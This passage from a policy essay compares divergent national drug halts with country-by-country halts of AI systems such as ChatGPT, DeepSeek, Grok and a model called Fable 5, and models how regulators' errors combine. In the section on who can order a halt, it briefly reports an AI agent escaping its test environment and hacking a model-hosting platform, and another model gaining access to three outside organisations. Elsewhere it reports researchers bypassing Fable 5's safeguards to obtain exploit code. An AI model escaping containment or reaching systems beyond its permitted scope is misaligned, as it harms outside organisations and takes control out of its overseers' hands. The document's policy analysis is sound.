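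This is why the re-examination of the RECORD trial reopened only the American market. CardioExchange's *With One Big Exception FDA Reviewers Back More Benign View* (2013) reports that most of FDA's reviewers had accepted a more benign view of the trial by June 2013. In Europe a lower probability of harm made no difference, because the benefit was still zero.

Pouwels and van Grootheest conclude that the weight regulators give to benefits and risks "seems mainly a subjective decision". The rest of the rule is not subjective, and regulators could show which part is by stating the weight openly. The Winton Centre came close to this by comparing clots with intensive-care admissions, so a reader who thinks a clot is twice as bad as an admission can recalculate the result.

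Regulators could also say, before new results arrive, which findings would change their decision, as EMA did when it suspended rosiglitazone.

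## What the drug splits imply for halting AI systems country by country

Governments have so far halted AI systems quickly, one country at a time, and without a common standard for how much evidence is enough, much as they halted the AstraZeneca vaccine in March 2021. Most of the AI halts concerned privacy or sexual images, not the large-scale dangers that worry AI researchers most, but they still show how such orders begin and end, and how far they reach.

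### Four halts and how they ended

On March 30, 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) records that its president issued the order alone, as an emergency measure, and that the full board ratified it on April 8. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data and had no legal basis for training its models on them. It also objected that ChatGPT gave false information about people and that OpenAI did not check users' ages, although it offered the service only to people 13 or over, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024).

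OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. In April the Garante promised to suspend the order if OpenAI met a list of conditions by the end of the month (Garante's *ChatGPT*). OpenAI restored access on April 28, after explaining more fully how it used data, giving people a way to object to that use, and starting to ask users to confirm their age.

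No other EU country blocked ChatGPT, although all of them applied the same data protection law to the same service. Their authorities set up a joint task force instead. By the tests used for drugs, this was only partly a split, because the other authorities had not finished examining ChatGPT and so had not concluded that it was lawful.

In January 2025 the Garante used the same legal power against the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek, a chatbot that millions of people had downloaded within days of its launch. The companies told the authority that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them, an answer the Garante (2025) called "entirely unsatisfactory". According to Romano, in *Data Sovereignty and AI Regulation*, the main ground for the order was that the companies' data practices were opaque. The ChatGPT order had been provisional, but D'Ottavio explains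 in *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation* that this one was definitive, so it could stay in force indefinitely.

Other governments took different measures against DeepSeek. South Korea's privacy regulator got the company to suspend new downloads in February 2025 but did not restrict existing users. It let downloads resume in late April after DeepSeek revised its privacy policy. Australia banned the app only from government devices. All three governments had much the same public information, but Australia was worried about national security and the other two about their citizens' data.

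The next halts concerned Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. People were using it to make sexual images of real women and children without their consent. Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block it, on January 10 and 11, 2026 (Ng and Tarigan, *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*, 2026). Indonesia cited its laws on digital safety and pornography, while Malaysia's regulator had found that xAI's safeguards did not work (NextShark, *Malaysia, Indonesia block Elon Musk’s Grok over explicit AI deepfakes*). Australia, the EU, Britain, India and France were also scrutinising Grok (The Nightly, *Malaysia and Indonesia block Elon Musk's chatbot, Grok*, 2026), but kept it available while they did so. Malaysia restored access after about two weeks and Indonesia, conditionally, after about three, both once X, the social network that includes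 Grok, had promised stronger safeguards.

The most far-reaching halt came from the United States. Anthropic released its Fable 5 model on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the US government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using Fable 5 or its less restricted sibling, Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. One government's order therefore removed both models from every country, leaving other regulators no decision to make about them.

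The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic, several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger. But if it was right, the halt prevented little harm, because an attacker could have used another model. Alternatives determine how much benefit patients lose when a drug is halted, and for AI systems they also determine how much harm a halt prevents.

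The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The filter also blocked harmless requests more often. Fortune (2026) reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, confirmed the change and said the government had been working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

The halts of ChatGPT, Grok and Fable 5 all ended because a company changed its product or promised to. Unlike FDA with dextropropoxyphene, the regulators did not wait for a long study. A developer can retrain a filter within two weeks, whereas Warner-Lambert could change troglitazone's label but not the molecule. Short halts are therefore more useful for AI than for drugs, if somebody checks whether the change works.

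### Who can order a halt in December 2026

The European Commission has the clearest legal powers. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand information, test a model, restrict its sale in the EU or have it withdrawn, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of annual sales. National authorities such as the Garante keep their own powers under data protection law.

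The Commission's first big cases concern two incidents in the summer of 2026. An OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the Commission's AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Commission could open formal investigations in December or January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

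Both incidents happened during testing, and the AI Act exempts research, so lawyers doubt that the Commission can act on them. Officials may argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research. Drug regulators do not have this problem, because they control trials as well as sales. FDA, for instance, put Valneva's new trials of Ixchiq on hold.

American policy is harder to describe, because the government seems to exercise a power it has disclaimed. In an executive order of June 2, 2026, the president favoured voluntary cooperation and expressly denied creating any authority to license AI models (Alston & Bird, 2026). Ten days later the export controls took Fable 5 offline. In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models, but it had still not published it in September (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI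 models remains hidden* (2026)). Later that month it announced an accord with AI companies, and the vice president praised working with them instead of regulating them (Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026)). The accord is nonbinding, though it now has deadlines, including one at the end of December for companies to hire outside safety auditors (Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026)).

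Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system. He adds that it is unclear whether the framework prevents companies from sharing their models with foreign governments. If it does, regulators elsewhere might have to make decisions about American models they had never been able to test.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills in Congress that would write the power to block dangerous models into law. None has passed. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, while the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would go furthest. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast models' capabilities grow, so it could restrict training as well as release. The commerce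 secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Until then, the government could stop a model without a settled way of deciding which models to stop.

International commitments amount to little more than a promise to exchange warnings. On November 9, 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which includes shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the agreement sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The alerts resemble the calls drug regulators hold to warn each other about emerging dangers, but no signatory has agreed to take any particular action in response to one.

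### What carries over from drugs

The drug cases show fairly clearly that relying on such alerts is risky. The FDA and EMA had the same data on rosiglitazone and talked closely, but still reached different decisions. Governments will differ at least as much over AI, because a decision to halt depends on how likely each harm is, how much the government cares about it, and what alternatives are available. A country with its own AI industry, for example, may have good substitutes for a foreign model and lose little by blocking it.

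If governments want to act together, they must therefore agree beforehand on what they will do with the evidence. They had no such agreement when the government halted Fable 5. The government may have had good reasons, but its letter gave no specific ones, so nobody outside could tell what the standard was or whether another model had also failed it. Anthropic protested that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new models from the leading developers. It later wrote that governments had "no agreed-upon standard for when to act" on such findings.

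The company is drafting a severity scale for methods of bypassing safeguards, together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each method on how far it takes users beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort those attacks need, and how easily others could find the method. This would help governments describe a danger in the same terms. But two governments could give a method the same score and still disagree about a halt, just as the French and European committees split over pioglitazone even though both called its cancer risk small. The scale would prevent such a split only if the governments also agreed on which score requires a halt.

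Under a more complete agreement, ten governments might each commit to stopping access to a model within three days if two independent testers can get it to carry out a specified cyberattack in at least 5 of 20 attempts. The developer could then fix the model and ask for another test, and access would resume if the attack succeeded no more than once in 100 attempts. A model that still had a true success rate of 5 per cent would pass the second test only about one time in 27. Governments might well disagree about these numbers, but they would do so before they knew whose model would be halted, and a company would know exactly how to end a halt.

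The conditions for ending a halt deserve as much attention as those for starting one. Because EMA and FDA had set different conditions for rosiglitazone, the same new analysis reopened only the American market. Two governments that halt an AI system on the same day could likewise split months later over whether to lift the halt, if one requires proof that the developer has fixed a fault and the other requires proof that the system is worth having.

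The retest matters because a promised safeguard may not work in practice, as the liver tests for troglitazone showed. Yet regulators lifted their halts on Grok on the basis of promises. A regulator that accepts a new filter or age check should measure how often the safeguard fails in ordinary use and decide in advance at what failure rate it would reimpose the halt.

Thresholds alone are not enough, because governments cannot write them for dangers they haven't imagined. Before March 2021, nobody had set a limit for brain clots with low platelets, so an agreement that listed only known harms would not have covered them. Governments can also agree on a procedure for unforeseen harms. European drug law already has one, which lets a country act alone in an emergency but requires a joint review afterwards. Countries still acted differently before the review, but the procedure set a time when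 somebody would have to reconcile their decisions.

### Where the comparison with drugs fails

When Britain banned triazolam, pharmacists there stopped dispensing it. A determined patient could perhaps get it abroad, but most people took something else. By contrast, people can get around a block on an online service within minutes by using software that makes them appear to be in another country. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) covers over 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries during Italy's ChatGPT block. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while interest in tools for avoiding censorship rose. The recovery does not prove that programmers evaded the block, since some may have switched to other tools or gone back to their old methods.

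A block that a few people get around is good enough if a government wants to keep most teenagers away from a chatbot. It isn't good enough for keeping capable attackers from using a model that writes malicious software, because the few who get around it are the people the government needs to stop.

Regulators also cannot recall a model once the developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can copy them and run the model on their own computers. DeepSeek had published weights, so the Garante could restrict what the two companies did with Italians' data but could not remove the copies other people already had. When a drug company stops production, by contrast, patients soon use up what is left. Suspension is a sensible precaution for drugs because both the sale and the halt are reversible. A decision to allow the release of weights is permanent,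 so a regulator ought to ask for stronger evidence of safety first.

An AI system can harm people in a country where nobody uses it, which a drug rarely does. Hugging Face and the three organisations that Anthropic's model entered were not harmed as customers, so a ban on selling the models involved would not have protected them. Only a government with authority over the developer or its computers could have stopped the tests. Indonesia blocked Grok for three weeks, but it had no power over how xAI trained the next version. For the most advanced models, that power lies mainly with the United States and China.

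Evidence about AI is also harder to get. Drug companies sometimes withheld or mishandled evidence, as Upjohn did with its trial on prisoners, but doctors everywhere could see their own patients fall ill, and health insurers had records that no drug company controlled. The most important evidence about an unreleased AI model is usually inside the company that made it. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, wrote the report after seeing internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

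Anthropic's reason may be good, since publishing such details might create the danger that regulators want to prevent. But a foreign government that reads the report has to take the main conclusion largely on trust. It could be in the position of a drug regulator that receives another agency's verdict without the trial data. Governments that halt AI systems may therefore often split because they won't have the same evidence, which is a simpler reason than FDA and EMA had.

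### Five regulators and one mistake

Suppose five countries each have a regulator that judges an AI system wrongly 10 per cent of the time, and that their errors are independent. The chance that all five are right is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, so the chance that at least one is wrong is 41 per cent.

How bad this is depends on who the error harms. If the system is safe, a regulator that halts it by mistake deprives people in that country of its benefits. On average, this happens in one country out of ten. A single regulator for all five countries, with the same error rate, would cause the same average loss, but one time in ten all five would lose the benefits at once. Separate drug regulators work much like separate AI regulators here, and a drug that one country wrongly permits also harms only the people who take it there.

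If the system is dangerous and its harm crosses borders, a single wrong permission exposes everyone. The chance of that is 41 per cent with five separate regulators, compared with 10 per cent if one of them decided for all. With 20 separate regulators it would be 88 per cent. To reduce the chance to 10 per cent with five regulators, each would have to wrongly permit such a system only about 2 per cent of the time.

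The table shows how the chances change with the rule for combining the five judgements, on the assumption that a dangerous system harms all five countries if any one of them permits it.

| Who decides | Chance that a dangerous system harms everyone | Chance that a safe system is stopped everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Each regulator, for its own country | 41% | 0.001% |
| One regulator, for all five | 10% | 10% |
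| A majority of the five, for all | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Any one regulator can halt it for all | 0.001% | 41% |

The last row resembles what happened to Fable 5, when one government's order removed a model from every country. If five governments each had that power, and each wrongly stopped 10 per cent of safe models, together they would stop about two safe models in five. That might be worth it if a dangerous model could kill millions of people, but it would be absurd for a model that gave bad legal advice.

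*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), by the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, calls this kind of problem the unilateralist's curse. In one of its examples, scientists have accidentally created an airborne form of HIV and must decide whether to publish the discovery. Publication might help people prepare defences, or help someone build a weapon. All of the scientists mean well and most think publishing is too risky, but any one of them can publish alone. Whoever does is likely to be the one who has most overestimated the benefits, just as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who has most overestimated the value of the prize. The more people who can act alone, the greater the overestimate is likely to be.

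A government that allows a developer to publish a dangerous model's weights creates this problem for others, unlike a regulator that permits a drug only for its own country. Bostrom and his colleagues propose that people in this position should lean towards conforming with the group. They can discuss their evidence before acting, consider what it implies that equally careful colleagues have declined to act, or follow the group's decision even when they still think it mistaken. By this reasoning, a government about to be the only one to allow a release should treat its isolation as evidence that it may be wrong.

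Real regulators' errors are correlated, though, and sharing evidence makes them more so. If all five read the same flawed safety test, it may mislead them all. Suppose that the shared evidence misleads everyone 5 per cent of the time, and that otherwise each regulator errs independently, just often enough to keep its overall error rate at 10 per cent. The chance that at least one errs falls from 41 to about 28 per cent, so shared evidence weakens the curse. But the chance that a majority errs rises from 0.9 to 5 per cent, because a vote cannot correct a mistake that most of the regulators share. If the five always erred together, both figures would be 10 per cent, the same as for a single regulator.

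Governments would do best to share the raw evidence but have more than one team examine it separately before they compare conclusions. FDA had patients' files instead of the company's summary, which allowed its reanalysis of the RECORD trial to find faults that EMA had not. Five AI regulators that all rely on one company's safety report provide little more protection than one regulator would.

The calculation also treats every unusual decision as an error, and many of the drug splits were not errors. Governments can create the same danger without misjudging the facts. Suppose a system would bring one country a benefit of 10 but, if dangerous, would do damage of 100, spread evenly over five countries. A government that counts only its own share of the damage, 20, will permit the system if it thinks the probability of danger is below 50 per cent. If it counted everyone's share, it would refuse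 at any probability above 10 per cent. At 30 per cent, permission gives the country an expected gain of 4 and the other four countries a combined expected loss of 24. More evidence would change that government's decision only if it raised the probability above 50 per cent. To prevent permission below that level, the other countries would need an agreement that made the government count their losses too.

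### Separate halts or joint ones?

Supporters of separate national halts can argue first that when each regulator decides for itself, one agency's error doesn't harm other countries. This holds for drugs and for AI systems whose harms stay local, such as a chatbot that gives bad advice to patients in one health service. It is weaker for Grok, because someone in a country that hasn't blocked it could still make a sexual image of an Indonesian woman and send it to people she knows. It fails for a system that can attack computers anywhere.

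When only some countries halt a system, researchers can also learn what the halt did by comparing them with the others. They studied the pauses in AstraZeneca vaccinations this way, and the study of Italian programmers relied on the same kind of comparison. If every country halts a system on the same day, nobody can tell what would have happened without the halt. But researchers can learn from these comparisons only if the harm is frequent enough to count and countries measure it the same way. They would learn little about a rare catastrophe, and if it crossed borders, there would be no unaffected country to compare with.

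The argument from speed is the most persuasive of the three. The president of the Garante could act alone to stop ChatGPT's use of data within a day and ask the board later. The European review of Ixchiq took four months from the Commission's request to its binding decision. A group of governments that had to agree before anyone could act would probably be slower still, and an AI agent can do a great deal of damage in four months. The need for speed doesn't mean the whole decision should stay national, because a government can act alone on the first day and accept a joint decision on the thirtieth. European drug law works roughly this way.

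The main argument for joint halts is that some dangers cross borders. A country that refuses to train a dangerous model gains little if its neighbour trains it, because it still bears the risk but gets none of the benefits. That gives it a reason not to refuse. Joint action also gives governments more leverage. Companies can abandon a small market or defy its regulators. Glaxo gave up Britain with little fuss while Warner-Lambert kept selling troglitazone in America, and DeepSeek's owners denied that Italian regulators had any authority over them. Companies would find it much harder to ignore the EU, the United States and Japan together.

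Opponents of joint halts reasonably fear that a joint body's mistakes would affect every member country, and rosiglitazone's early years show that careful agencies can make the same mistake together. A joint body could also be too reluctant to act if any member could veto a halt. The largest AI companies might find it too easy to influence, since they would have only one set of officials to persuade. Governments can reduce the first of these dangers by leaving each country free to be stricter at home, as France was when its health insurance stopped paying for pioglitazone while the drug was still licensed in Europe.

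These arguments favour different rules for different decisions. A government should be able to block a service on its own territory without asking anyone, because the block is reversible and a mistaken one mostly harms its own citizens. Publishing the weights of a very capable model, or training one that might escape its developer's control, should need the agreement of several governments, because a mistaken permission cannot be undone and other countries share the consequences. An order like the one against Fable 5 falls between these cases. That order was reversible, but it cut off access for people around the world, so other governments had a reasonable claim to see the evidence and to take part in any review that extended it beyond a few weeks.

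Such an agreement would work only if the governments that can stop training took part, including at least the United States and China. Neither has signed even the Paris Call's promise to share alerts. Until both join, other governments can agree on common thresholds for what they allow in their own markets, which could influence developers who want to sell there. Those thresholds would have little effect on a model that a company trains and uses only internally.
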